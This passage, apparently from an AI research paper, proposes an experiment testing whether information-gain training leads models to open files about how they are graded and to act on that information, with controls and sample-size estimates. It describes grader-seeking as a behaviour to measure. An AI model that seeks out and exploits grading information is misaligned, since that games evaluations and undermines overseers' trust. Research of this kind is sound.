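A direct experiment would combine the two kinds of study. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same questioning tasks, one with outcome rewards alone and one with answer-conditioned information gain added. Both copies would then do ordinary programming work in a folder with two equally prominent extra files, one about how the work would be graded and one about the building's heating. Neither file would help with the task, and opening either would lower the score slightly. If the copy trained with information gain opened both files more often than the other copy did, it would have acquired a general habit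 of reading, while opening only the grading file more often would show a more specific tendency to seek information about grading.

The same experiment could record whether each copy wrote about its grader and whether it believed what it found. For example, the prompt could name one grading program and the file could name another, with good evidence in the folder that the file was correct. A copy that opened the file but still worked to satisfy the program named in the prompt would have gathered information without using it.

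Such an experiment would need 500 samples from each copy to have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 33% in the rate of opening a file. The researchers would also have to repeat the training several times, because models trained with the same reward can differ by chance. They could also train further copies on tasks where the rewarded unknowns include facts about the test. If only those copies later looked for the grader, the cause would be the designer's choice of unknowns rather than the reward for information itself.
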